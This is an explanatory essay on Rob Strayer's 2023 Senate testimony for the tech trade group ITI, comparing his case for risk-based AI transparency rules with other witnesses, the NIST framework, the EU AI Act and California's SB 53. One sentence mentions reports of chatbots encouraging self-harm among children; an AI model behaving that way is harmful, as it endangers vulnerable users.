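# Rob Strayer's industry case for risk-based AI transparency rules

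## Who Rob Strayer is and what the 2023 Senate hearing was about

Rob Strayer is an American lawyer and former diplomat who led global policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, from 2020 to 2024. On 12 September 2023, Strayer testified for ITI before a US Senate subcommittee that was considering what companies should have to tell the public about their artificial intelligence (AI). ITI uses "transparency" to mean being clear about how an AI system works and how its makers built it. Strayer argued that transparency rules should be stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Strayer also said that Congress should look first to existing law and international technical standards, and that no rule should force a company to reveal its source code.

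### Career

Strayer came to AI policy from national security and diplomacy. From 2006 to 2011 he was deputy staff director of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, where he focused on counterterrorism, according to *State Department's Rob Strayer Begins Work Leading International Engagement*, a notice from CCIA, another technology trade association. In 2012 he became general counsel at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee under Senator Bob Corker. There he led the drafting of a law that put new sanctions on US adversaries, according to CERAWeek's conference biography, *Rob Strayer*.

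In September 2017 Strayer moved to the State Department as deputy assistant secretary for cyber and international communications and information policy. Much of his work involved talking with other governments about their rules for the digital economy and cybersecurity. *Robert Strayer*, a biography from the Vandenberg Coalition, whose advisory board he sits on, mentions dozens of these dialogues. It also records that the president made him an ambassador in 2018 to lead a US delegation of more than 90 people to a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

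The part of the job most relevant to his later testimony concerned China. Countries were choosing suppliers for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, and the Trump administration was urging allies to avoid companies it saw as under Chinese government influence. Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept. cyber leader Strayer decamps for senior post* describes Strayer as being at the forefront of that effort. Senator Jerry Moran drew on this history at the 2023 hearing when he asked Strayer about a new phone from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and about American limits on technology exports.

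Strayer's three years of discussing regulation with foreign governments show in his testimony. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, Strayer (2023) presented AI regulation as part of a contest between countries and warned that broad, prescriptive rules could cede the American lead to competitors, "including authoritarian nations". He also wanted US rules to match international standards. It is harder to tell how much of the case is his own and how much is ITI's, because the testimony relies on transparency principles that ITI published in 2022, when Strayer was already running its policy team.

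Strayer left ITI in 2024, by June at the latest. *Movers and Shakers* (2024), a column from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reported that Sean Murphy would take over Strayer's post that month, and Axios' *Tech Policy* (2024) reported the appointment on 7 June. Strayer may have left earlier, since CERAWeek lists him as president of the Critical Minerals Forum for a session on 18 March 2024, though the organisers could have updated the biography afterwards. Some pages still list the ITI job, including *Robert Strayer* from ITIF, a Washington think tank.

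The Critical Minerals Forum is a nonprofit consortium of miners, processors, investors and manufacturers, with seed funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Aspen Digital's *Rob Strayer*, the Forum forecasts supply, demand, costs and prices, and uses the forecasts to help buyers and mines reach deals. Scheyder (2025), in *Pentagon’s AI metals program goes private in bid to boost Western supply*, reported that the Forum had taken over a government-built AI model meant to estimate what a metal should cost without Chinese market manipulation. Strayer does not appear to have spoken publicly on AI regulation since leaving ITI. His 2023 testimony is therefore evidence of what he argued on ITI's behalf at the time, and ITI's later positions can't be attributed to him.

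### ITI and its members

Strayer told the Senate that ITI's members include makers of hardware, software, semiconductors and network equipment, along with cybersecurity, internet and digital services companies. Some build AI models, and some put AI into products for consumers, businesses and governments. In written answers after the hearing, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that ITI "primarily represents large technology sector companies".

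Strayer made that remark in answer to two senators. Peter Welch had asked whether AI would concentrate more power in the largest technology firms, and Ted Cruz had asked how smaller businesses were reacting to the push for regulation. Strayer gave both nearly the same paragraph, adding that ITI's members rely on startups as partners and on small businesses as customers. He also told Cruz that haphazard or overly broad rules would hurt companies of all sizes, especially small ones. That may well be right, but he did not report any small company's view in his answer.

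A trade association looks for positions that all its members can support, and at ITI the policy division does this work. ANSI's notice of the 2024 appointment of a new policy chief describes a team that looks for ways to expand opportunities for member companies on AI, trade, tax, privacy and other subjects, with further teams in Europe, Asia and the Americas. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, said in the notice that the new chief would help "craft and build consensus". Positions reached this way tend to be worded broadly enough to suit companies with different businesses, and outsiders cannot see which members wanted more regulation and which wanted less.

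ITI's members that sell in many countries save money when rules are the same everywhere. Those that build models have trade secrets to protect, and they benefit if customers who choose a risky use share the duties attached to it. But Cruz argued that strict rules might also help large companies by shielding them from competition, since they can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. ITI's opposition to heavy rules therefore cannot simply be attributed to self-interest. Self-interest could more easily explain its statements about how responsibly its members already behave, because those members pay ITI to represent them.

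### The hearing of 12 September 2023

The hearing took place before the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, part of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, chaired it, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ranking member, or senior Republican. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than a year before, and Congress was trying to catch up. Blackburn called it "kind of AI Week on the Hill" because a Judiciary subcommittee was holding its own AI hearing that afternoon and the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's closed AI forums was the next day.

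Hickenlooper set out three purposes: to help Americans understand what AI can and cannot do, to reduce its risks to consumers, and to raise public trust in it through transparency. Blackburn wanted safety balanced against "the preservation of an innovative economy" and warned against giving China an advantage. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, described a case from her state in which a scammer used AI to imitate a daughter's voice, told her family that she had been in a car accident, and demanded $10,000.

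Hickenlooper and Blackburn had begun their inquiry with a U.S. Senate letter of 19 April 2023, in which they asked five questions about the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published that January. They asked how companies planned to build safe and transparent AI for consumers, how the framework fitted their practices, what further help NIST could give, what case studies or tutorials they would contribute, and how best to help consumers understand and trust AI. The letter went to six trade associations, including ITI, although Senator John Hickenlooper's office announced it under the headline *Hickenlooper, Blackburn Call on Tech Companies to Lead Responsible AI Use* (2023) and he later described it as a letter to tech companies.

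ITI replied on 1 June. At the hearing, Hickenlooper said the responses showed that the framework was helping companies build accountability, transparency and fairness into their products. This evidence was secondhand, since the associations were reporting on their own members' conduct.

Four witnesses testified:

- Victoria Espinel, chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents business software companies, urged Congress to pass an AI law without waiting.
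- Ramayya Krishnan, dean of the Heinz College at Carnegie Mellon University, called for standards on the data and models behind high-risk uses.
- Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organisation WITNESS, spoke about deepfakes and asked for rules founded on people's rights.
- Rob Strayer, for ITI, asked Congress to examine existing law before writing new law.

Two of the four witnesses represented industry, and they disagreed about how soon to legislate. The senators mostly asked Strayer about privacy law, export controls, malicious users and deepfakes. His written testimony and written answers are better sources for the details of his case.

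### Developers, deployers and risk

Espinel gave the hearing's clearest account of the distinction between developers and deployers, on which Strayer also relied. A developer is the organisation that builds an AI system, such as a software firm that produces a speech recognition program. A deployer is the organisation that decides to use a system for some purpose, such as a bank that uses one to screen loan applications. The developer can describe the data used to train the system, but once it has sold the product it generally cannot see how the customer uses it. The bank can see which loans it made, whether a member of staff reviewed the decisions, and who complained. A law that required the developer to report on loan outcomes, or the bank to document training data it had never seen, would place the duty on a party that lacks the information.

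Strayer's written testimony also concluded that each organisation's responsibilities should depend on its role. The distinction is less clear in practice, because one company can both develop and use AI. Espinel told the senators that BSA's members do both, and Strayer described ITI's membership in similar terms.

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Strayer's example of a use that needs little oversight was predictive text in an email, and Espinel's was a reminder that a message is missing its attachment. Her high-risk examples were systems that decide whether someone gets housing, a job, credit, schooling, health care or insurance. These uses are high-risk because a bad outcome could seriously affect a person's health, safety, freedom or rights. Krishnan also listed autonomous vehicles as high-risk.

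The approach attaches duties to how a technology is used, so the same technology can be heavily regulated in one setting and almost unregulated in another. Strayer applied this even to foundation models, the general models that other companies adapt to many purposes. In his answers to Cruz, he argued that such a model should face high-risk obligations only where someone puts it to a high-risk use. He also objected to laws that label an entire technology or sector of the economy as high-risk, because they would cover many harmless uses.

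### The NIST framework

NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department that works on measurement and standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework, or NIST AI RMF, gives organisations a method for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage.

The bank's loan system can illustrate them. Governing means setting policies and deciding who answers for the system. Mapping means working out what the system will do, whom it will affect and what could go wrong, such as turning down qualified applicants from one neighbourhood. Measuring means testing for that harm and recording the results. Managing means deciding how to respond to the results, whether by correcting the system, restricting it, adding human review or withdrawing it. Espinel noted in written testimony that the framework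 also addresses trade-offs between good qualities. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect its fairness.

The framework is voluntary, so a company may adopt all, part or none of it without penalty from NIST. Strayer told the senators that ITI and its members had helped develop the framework and were "actively adopting it", and he advised policymakers to begin by studying how companies used it. He also wrote that it captured many practices companies were already following. If so, adoption alone shows little about whether the framework has changed what companies do.

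Voluntary guidelines can become mandatory, and the government's own use of AI was the most likely place for that to start. In July 2023, MeriTalk reported, three House Democrats asked the White House budget office to make federal agencies adopt the AI framework. Moran was seeking a similar requirement through the annual defence bill. NIST's cybersecurity framework was a precedent, as it is voluntary for companies but has been mandatory for federal agencies since 2017. Strayer partly supported this approach, testifying that ITI had encouraged the administration to explore building the AI framework into federal contracts. Espinel wanted a law that went further, requiring companies to run risk management programmes wherever they build or use AI in high-risk ways.

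### The case in outline

Strayer's argument can be broken into seven steps. (1) The United States leads the world in AI, whose global benefits Strayer put at $14 trillion to $25 trillion, and stifling rules would drive research and investment abroad. (2) Public trust increases the use of AI, and transparency is a key way to earn that trust. (3) The harm AI can do depends on how it is used, so transparency duties should grow with the risk and suit the people who need the information. (4) Developers and deployers have different roles, so the law should divide responsibilities between them, and deployers should inform consumers. (5) Existing laws on copyright, consumer protection, product liability and civil rights already cover many AI harms, so Congress should first identify the harms those laws miss, through a gap analysis, and legislate only for these. (6) Regulators cannot apply risk rules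 effectively without agreed ways of measuring risk, so new requirements should follow consensus standards, which companies and experts settle through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. (7) Forced disclosure of source code would endanger trade secrets and could help attackers manipulate AI systems, so transparency rules should not require it. Strayer concluded that government should limit itself to critical risks in specific uses of AI.

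## What AI transparency is for and who should provide it

In *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems*, the paper Strayer's testimony relied on, ITI (2022) advised lawmakers to decide who needs information about an AI system, and why, before requiring companies to provide any. A job applicant, an engineer and a safety regulator have different questions, and an answer written for one may be useless to the others.

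### ITI's definitions and audiences

ITI treated explainability and disclosure as two forms of transparency. Citing an international standard, it defined explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. For example, a bank's loan system might show that it turned an applicant down mainly because of a short credit history. The applicant would then know the reason for the decision, but not whether it was fair. Disclosure means telling people that they are using or talking to an AI system, usually while they are doing so.

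ITI wanted any law to define these words precisely. It criticised the draft EU AI Act for using "transparency" in two ways. One article seemed to be about understanding a system, and another was about telling people that AI was present. The distinctions are hard to keep straight, and ITI itself described explainability as answering the question "why" and, lower on the same page, as focused more on "the how".

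The most practical part of the paper is a chart that matches audiences with purposes:

| Audience | What transparency should help them do |
|---|---|
| Users | Know that they are dealing with AI, understand how it reached a decision, and seek redress |
| Researchers and developers | Test and validate the system |
| Regulators and outside auditors | Evaluate the system's safety or other features |
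| Integrators and providers, who put AI into products and services | Investigate an incident |

These purposes require different documents. For consumers, ITI recommended a plain-language account of how the system works, how people should expect to use it and where it performs poorly. For a regulator, it suggested reporting the system's scores on standard test datasets, how often it makes different kinds of error and how it compares with human performance. ITI also warned that an explanation can make people too confident in a system.

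### The four claims in the testimony

In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Strayer made four claims about transparency rules. The first was that requirements should depend on risk, because a rule covering harmless uses would burden companies without giving users much information. This is persuasive for expensive requirements, since few people would want a company to document how its spam filter makes each decision. It is less persuasive for a simple notice, because telling customers that they are talking to a machine costs very little.

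Second, Strayer claimed that a rule should fit its audience and purpose. What the audience already knows affects which facts a company should give, how many, and in what form.

Strayer's third claim was that deployers should tell consumers about an AI system when it plays a significant role in a decision or interacts with them directly. ITI had justified this in 2022 by saying that a developer cannot foresee every use of its system, while the deployer chooses how to use it. ITI had also written that "only the actual deployer" should be responsible. Developers were to make sure that their terms of sale did not forbid disclosure.

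Finally, Strayer asked Congress to keep the rules flexible and never to require companies to reveal source code or other sensitive intellectual property. Flexibility matters because some details would help wrongdoers. For example, a bank that published exactly how it detects fraud would teach fraudsters to avoid detection. Strayer wrote that forcing companies to release source code would put trade secrets and security at risk, and could also go against accepted practice in digital trade.

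ITI's 2022 paper gives another reason, probably the best one, which is that source code would not show how an AI system made a particular decision. A modern AI model stores what it learns from data as a vast set of numbers, so someone turned down for a loan would learn almost nothing from the code.

These are all stronger objections to publishing code than to letting a regulator inspect it in confidence. ITI seemed to allow for inspection in 2022, when it asked that any request for source code include an explanation of who needed access and why. Strayer objected more strongly in his written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. He told Cruz that giving source code to market surveillance authorities, the European regulators that check products on sale, could "significantly impede innovation", but did not explain how.

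### What Strayer left out or narrowed

The testimony omits two of ITI's 2022 positions, including its support for laws that would let people ask for clear information about an AI decision that harmed their fundamental rights, and contest it where appropriate. ITI compared this to privacy laws that let people request a review of fully automated decisions. The omission matters because, with disclosure alone, a rejected applicant learns that a machine was involved but has no way to respond. Strayer cited the 2022 paper in a footnote, so ITI had probably not abandoned the idea, but a senator who read only the testimony would not have known about it.

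ITI also preferred duties that begin only after a company has put a system into use. It thought earlier requirements would be "difficult, if not impossible, to efficiently implement", and that starting later would help protect source code. But people may then be harmed before anyone outside the company can look for that harm.

After the hearing, Strayer also narrowed his position on notice. Hickenlooper asked in writing whether consumers should be told when they are dealing with generative AI. Strayer said yes, for systems with "the potential to materially deceive or influence a user's decision-making", and suggested pop-up screens, push notifications and written disclaimers. A chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours would need a notice under his testimony but might not under this answer, and the shop would presumably decide. When Hickenlooper asked Krishnan a similar question at the hearing,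 Krishnan set no such threshold and said that people need to know whenever they are interacting with an AI system, as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*.

### A hiring tool built on another company's model

The claim that deployers are best placed to inform people is easiest to test on a product with several makers. Suppose a retailer ranks job applications using software bought from a small vendor, which built it on a large AI company's foundation model. The software gives one applicant a low score, and the retailer rejects her.

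| Organisation | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company, which developed the model | The training data, its own test results, the model's known weaknesses | The job, the applicants and who got an interview |
| Vendor, which developed the hiring tool | The criteria it gave the model, its own tests of the scores | The model's training data and the retailer's final decisions |
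| Retailer, which deploys the tool | The job, the applications, the cut-off score and any human review | How the tool weighs one part of an application against another |

The retailer should be the one to tell the applicant that AI helped to assess her. It chose to use the tool and is already in contact with her, while the AI company does not know she exists. ITI made much the same argument about general-purpose AI in 2022.

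Explaining the score is harder. Suppose the tool marks people down for career gaps. The retailer sees only the score. The vendor could find the problem by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the gap, but it might need the AI company's test results to learn whether the model caused it. The retailer can pass on an explanation only if the other two companies supply one.

Strayer partly anticipated this problem. He wrote that ITI supported sharing information between developers and deployers. He also told Cruz that it supported provisions in the EU's draft law that would divide responsibilities so that companies using a foundation model for a high-risk purpose could comply. But he did not ask Congress to require sharing. A small vendor has little power to demand test results from a large AI company. If the AI company refuses, the retailer may have to tell the applicant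 that it doesn't know why she scored badly.

A regulator could learn a lot without seeing source code. It could ask the retailer how often men and women reached the interview stage, ask the vendor for its tests, and submit paired applications itself. This supports ITI's view that code is the wrong thing to ask for. But a duty on the retailer alone would not be enough, because the regulator would also need records from the vendor and perhaps the AI company. If duties began only after deployment, the tool would already have ranked real applicants by the time the regulator looked.

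### Model cards or audited records

Strayer cited model cards as evidence that developers already provide information. A model card is a short document on a model's features, limits, intended uses and data sources. He told the senators that ITI's members were producing these cards in plain language for consumers, and in a reply to Blackburn he called them "pretty fulsome explanations". A card could help the vendor in the hiring example decide whether a model is suitable for ranking people, although the developer decides what the card includes. It would help the applicant less, because she may not know which model scored her.

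In written testimony for the same Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Krishnan instead criticised "the unwillingness of the leading vendors to disclose" the nature and origin of their training data. Both accounts could be accurate, since a card can name broad types of data without showing where the data came from or whether the developer had the right to use it.

Krishnan wanted Congress to require developers to record, in standard documents, the sources of their data, their rights to use it and their checks for bias. An outside auditor would verify the record, as auditors do with company accounts. For high-stakes uses, including recruiting, Krishnan also wanted a validation report on the whole AI system. NIST would develop the standards, and the auditor would test the system against them before anyone deployed it.

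Krishnan agreed with Strayer that the heaviest requirements should apply to high-risk uses. They disagreed over whether outsiders should check developers' statements, and Krishnan's argument for checks is stronger where the stakes are high. A retailer cannot test a vendor's claim about training data, and the vendor has a commercial reason to believe it. Audits would cost money, though, and would be harder for a small vendor to afford than a large one.

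More than two years later, in December 2025, senators were still pressing for better disclosure. They wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and five other companies to request timely and consistent disclosures when models come out, according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025). Reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm among children prompted the letters. The letters show that some senators found voluntary disclosure inadequate, but they do not measure the quality of model cards.

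Gregory objected to basing the rules on risk at all. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he argued that high-risk uses may be hard to define because the danger depends on context and varies between groups. He wrote that risk-based rules also leave much of the judgement to companies and may leave gaps in protection for the people already most exposed to harm. He wanted the law to start from constitutional and human rights, and to spread responsibility along a "pipeline" that includes the makers of foundation models, who would have to document their models, test them before release and accept outside audits.

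A rights-based approach would have a clear advantage for the rejected applicant because her protection would not depend on whether someone had put the tool in the right risk category. ITI's 2022 support for a right to challenge decisions shows that the risk-based and rights-based approaches can overlap. Gregory detailed his proposal for images, audio and video, but said much less about what a rights-based rule would require of a hiring tool or a bank.

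### Deepfakes and labels

Leaving disclosure to deployers works least well for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Under ITI's definition, the scammer in Cantwell's example was the deployer because he decided what the AI system was for. He would not have told the family that their daughter's voice was fake, so any marking has to come from the developer of the voice tool or from a company that carries the content.

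Krishnan therefore asked Congress to require every model that produces content, whether open or closed, to label its output and come with a tool that detects the label. One method is a watermark, a signal that software can find in an image or recording. Another is provenance data, a record of how someone made and edited a file. Krishnan said this would also help developers, who need to know how much of the material they collect for training came from other AI models. He acknowledged that text was a harder problem and told Cantwell that it needed more research.

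Gregory supported common standards for labelling but opposed a blanket legal requirement. He pointed out that people can crop out a visible mark and that a provenance record does not prove a video is truthful. A citizen journalist might avoid provenance tools for safety reasons and then find that viewers distrusted genuine footage. He wanted the record to show how AI was involved without identifying who made the content. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, went further and argued that mandatory labels on all AI output would be neither reasonable nor effective.

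Strayer answered Cantwell's questions on deepfakes briefly, partly to avoid repeating the other witnesses. He stressed the need for an open provenance standard, so that different companies' products could read the same records, and for digital literacy, so that the public would understand them. He saw an important role for Congress and thought NIST could help develop standards. He suggested that international work go through a group of companies and other interested parties, modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which large platforms had developed practices for removing extremist content.

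These measures would help people check content from companies that cooperate, such as news organisations and the larger AI developers. They would do little to stop a scammer whose tool doesn't mark its output. Mandatory labels would also do little, since a determined scammer could look for software that doesn't add them and a parent on the telephone has no label to read. A requirement could still reduce casual misuse by covering developers that would not join a voluntary scheme.

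Mandatory labels are back before Congress. On 25 June 2026, three senators introduced a bill covering AI-made content and chatbots, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026). The bill would require providers of generative AI to attach a visible label and a machine-readable record of which system made the content and when, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026). The US Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) would also require providers to work with online platforms on compliance. It exempts content that a provider makes solely for internal research and does not intend to release.

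### Duties on developers in Europe and California

The European Union has given developers some of the disclosure duties that ITI wanted to leave to deployers. Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Act uses "provider" to mean the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, but ITI's 2022 paper treated the word as roughly equivalent to "deployer". Under the Act, providers must design systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The stated aim is to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

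The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, as the law firm Reed Smith explains in *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. A voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to combine digitally signed records with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The signed records resemble the open provenance standard that Strayer favoured, and software can look for the watermark if the record is lost.

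It is too early to judge compliance with the marking duty. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Content made before 2 August needs no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

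The retailer's hiring tool falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The employer must tell applicants about the tool, as Strayer would want, and the vendor must tell the employer how it works and where it fails. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* reports that the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027, so applicants will have to wait.

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, the companies at the start of the chain, to keep technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of their training content, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. This makes the sharing that ITI supported a legal duty, while still protecting trade secrets. Most free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, so a vendor that chose one is not guaranteed the same information.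 The obligations have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later, as Massa, Grech and Scicluna note.

The Act's rules on source code, as adopted in 2024, are close to what ITI asked for in 2022. Regulators may see the code of a high-risk system only if they give reasons, need it to check compliance, and have found that tests and documents are not enough.

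California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish something like a model card. This report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions, and is due by the time the model is released. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken security, which addresses much of Strayer's concern about intellectual property. However, the release deadline conflicts with ITI's preference for duties that begin only after deployment. SB 53 would do little for the rejected applicant, because it is mainly about catastrophes and does not require anyone to explain a hiring decision.

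## When a new AI law is justified

California and the EU wrote new laws to get more information out of AI developers. Strayer wanted Congress to write one only after finding a particular harm that existing law could not deal with. In written testimony, Strayer described the inquiry that should come first. He did not number the steps, but they run in this order:

1. Identify a risk in a specific use of AI.
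2. Work out which existing laws apply to that risk.
3. Identify any harm that those laws miss.
4. Find out whether a consensus standard could deal with that harm.
5. Legislate only for what remains, and match the new rule to international standards wherever possible.

For the retailer's hiring tool, Congress would start with the risk that the tool unfairly rejects women, rather than with AI or recruitment in general. It would then identify what employment discrimination law misses and check whether there was an agreed standard for testing such tools. Any new law would cover only the remaining problem.

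Reviewing existing law first stops Congress from banning what is already illegal and makes conflicting instructions from different agencies less likely. But Strayer did not say who should do the review or when it should end, so a legislator who dislikes regulation could always ask for more study.

Agencies would also need staff with the expertise to do this review. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, proposed almost the same starting question at the hearing. He thought existing law would cover most concerns, but said agencies would need much more AI expertise to apply old statutes to new problems, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Krishnan agreed and suggested scholarships for students who would then work in government. Strayer told Hickenlooper in writing that several agencies already had enough legal authority to carry out AI policy, but did not discuss whether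 they had the staff.

### Existing laws and the privacy gap

Strayer matched six areas of law with harms that they might address:

| Existing law | AI-related harm or dispute |
|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and related laws | Bias and discrimination |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practices, including misrepresentation using AI |
| Product liability law | Physical injury from products that contain AI |
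| Copyright Act of 1976 | Use of copyrighted work as training data, and rights in AI-generated content |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and other sector privacy laws | Privacy harms, including inaccurate data |
| First Amendment case law and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act | Disputes over AI-generated content and free expression |

The list is a good guide to where Congress should look, but a law can be relevant to a harm without preventing it. In 2023, for example, the courts had not settled whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. Unlike the other laws listed, the First Amendment and Section 230, in the last row, mostly limit liability. Section 230 protects online services from many lawsuits over what their users post.

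Title VII is a better example for Strayer. It forbids employers to discriminate by sex, race and certain other characteristics, whether a manager or a computer program makes the choice. An employer can break it unintentionally by using a selection method that screens out one group and isn't necessary for the job. A woman whom the retailer's tool marked down for a career gap might therefore have a case. But she would see only her own rejection, and the pattern would show up only in the results for all applicants. A gap analysis limited to whether the conduct was illegal would find no gap, even though she had little chance of using the law.

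Protection under existing law also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination of this kind. The statute did not change and applicants can still sue, but they have less help from federal agencies.

Privacy was the only gap that Strayer conceded outright. He wrote that the lack of a general federal privacy law left "an undeniable regulatory gap", which sector laws such as HIPAA only partly fill. ITI had testified in favor of a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, and Strayer called such a law a necessary complement to any AI legislation.

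Even where Strayer agreed that a new law was necessary, he wanted a narrow one, and he did not want Congress to use a privacy bill to regulate AI. ITI had objected that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that never became law, would require companies to evaluate the design and impact of their algorithms. ITI considered this requirement premature and so broad that it could have covered every algorithm, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

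### Standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The fourth step relies on Strayer's claim that without specific standards for managing risk, including ways to measure and evaluate models, "it will not be possible to implement regulations effectively". A law that requires companies to test for bias is hard to enforce if each company can choose its own definition of bias.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the retailer, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the required experience. A tool that selects exactly those 100 people makes no errors for either sex, but it passes women at only two-thirds the rate for men. The vendor could correctly report an error rate of zero while a regulator correctly reported a large disparity.

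In 1978, US agencies adopted a rough rule for this problem in hiring. If one group passed at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, they would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. With 60 men passing, the rule would flag any result below 48 women. The employer could then try to show that the experience requirement was necessary for the job. Agencies applied this rule for decades without an international standard for AI, so Strayer's "not possible" is too strong, at least for harms that regulators can count.

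Some disagreements about measurement may never go away. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee printed with the hearing, Hodan Omaar of ITIF argued that fairness is subjective and depends on context, so technical standards alone cannot settle it. If so, Congress could wait indefinitely for experts to agree on something that is a political choice.

Strayer's main example of a useful standard was ISO/IEC 42001, which a joint committee of two international standards bodies was still writing at the time of the hearing. He said it would cover an organisation's processes for developing or using AI, including those for dealing with bias, safety, security, privacy and transparency. The two bodies published it in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, decide who is responsible, assess risks and effects on people, check its own performance and correct problems.

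An outside auditor can certify that an organisation's management system meets the standard, but the certificate does not apply to a particular model or product. If the vendor of the hiring tool had one, the retailer would know that the vendor had a process for looking for bias, but not how much bias remained in the tool. The standard also sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. It helps a company organise its work, but is much less useful for measuring models, which Strayer said regulation needed.

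Later events in Europe give his premise more support. The EU asked its own standards bodies to turn the AI Act's general duties into technical requirements, and they fell behind schedule, which was a main reason the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules. Companies had trouble preparing for a law whose technical details were missing. But making rules wait for standards also delays protection for people affected by high-risk systems.

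### Espinel, Cruz and Thierer

Espinel, the other industry witness, wanted Congress to act much sooner. In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), she wrote that best-practice documents had helped but were "not enough", and at the hearing she said that BSA did not consider the NIST framework sufficient. She wanted the law to require companies to have risk management programmes, conduct annual impact assessments for high-risk uses, and publicly certify that they had done both.

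An impact assessment is a documented review of the harms a system could cause and the steps taken against them. Espinel pointed out that privacy laws in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia already required similar assessments for some uses of personal data, so companies would have some existing practice to build on.

Her best example, in the version that the Senate Commerce Committee published, was an algorithm that hospitals used to find patients in need of urgent care. It used past spending on a patient to predict future need. Black patients had historically received less spending because they had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Researchers discovered this when the algorithm was already in wide use. An impact assessment might have caught the problem at the design stage by prompting someone to ask whether spending was a good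 substitute for need, which a ban on discrimination would not have done.

Strayer told Senator Welch that ITI's members were already committed to using impact and risk assessments to reduce bias. Espinel said much the same about many of BSA's members. The two associations therefore disagreed mainly about whether the law should require these assessments. Espinel had the better argument on this point, because a legal requirement would also cover companies that would otherwise skip them. It would add costs for small firms, but she would have limited it to high-risk uses.

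Senator Cruz wanted to go more slowly than either of them. In a statement printed by the Senate Commerce Committee, he urged Congress to "pause before we regulate" and opposed licences, a new agency and mandatory impact assessments before companies could use AI. Like Strayer, he wanted a full review of existing law first, and he named the Civil Rights Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But he called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI "a clear abuse of authority", whereas Strayer had listed the Commission's powers among the laws that could deal with AI harms.

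Thierer (2023), a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, wrote to the subcommittee that government should make full use of its existing powers, including product recalls, the law on deceptive practices, and the courts, before adding new ones. He wanted policy to judge AI systems by their performance rather than their design. He also opposed mandatory audits and impact assessments, because companies may update a system weekly or even daily, and an official review could be out of date before it was finished.

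That objection works well against a rule that makes companies wait for government approval, but Espinel had not proposed one. Under her plan, companies would assess their own systems, so a regulator's backlog would not delay any launch, though a yearly assessment could still miss a change made the following week. Thierer's preference for dealing with proven harms also has a drawback. As with the hospital algorithm, patients may suffer for years before anyone has proof.

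### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

All of these proposals tie risk to particular uses, but in 2023 the EU was considering putting duties on foundation models themselves. Strayer told Cruz in writing that both the European Parliament's draft and the member states' draft would apply high-risk obligations to the development of these models. That conflicted with his view that only a high-risk use should trigger such duties. He also asked for clearer definitions to distinguish foundation models from general-purpose AI systems.

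The case for Strayer's view is that a general model can do anything from suggesting recipes to ranking job applicants, and most of its uses are harmless. The case against it is that some dangers are present wherever the model is deployed. If a model can help untrained people make a biological weapon, its developer is better placed to discover this than thousands of separate customers.

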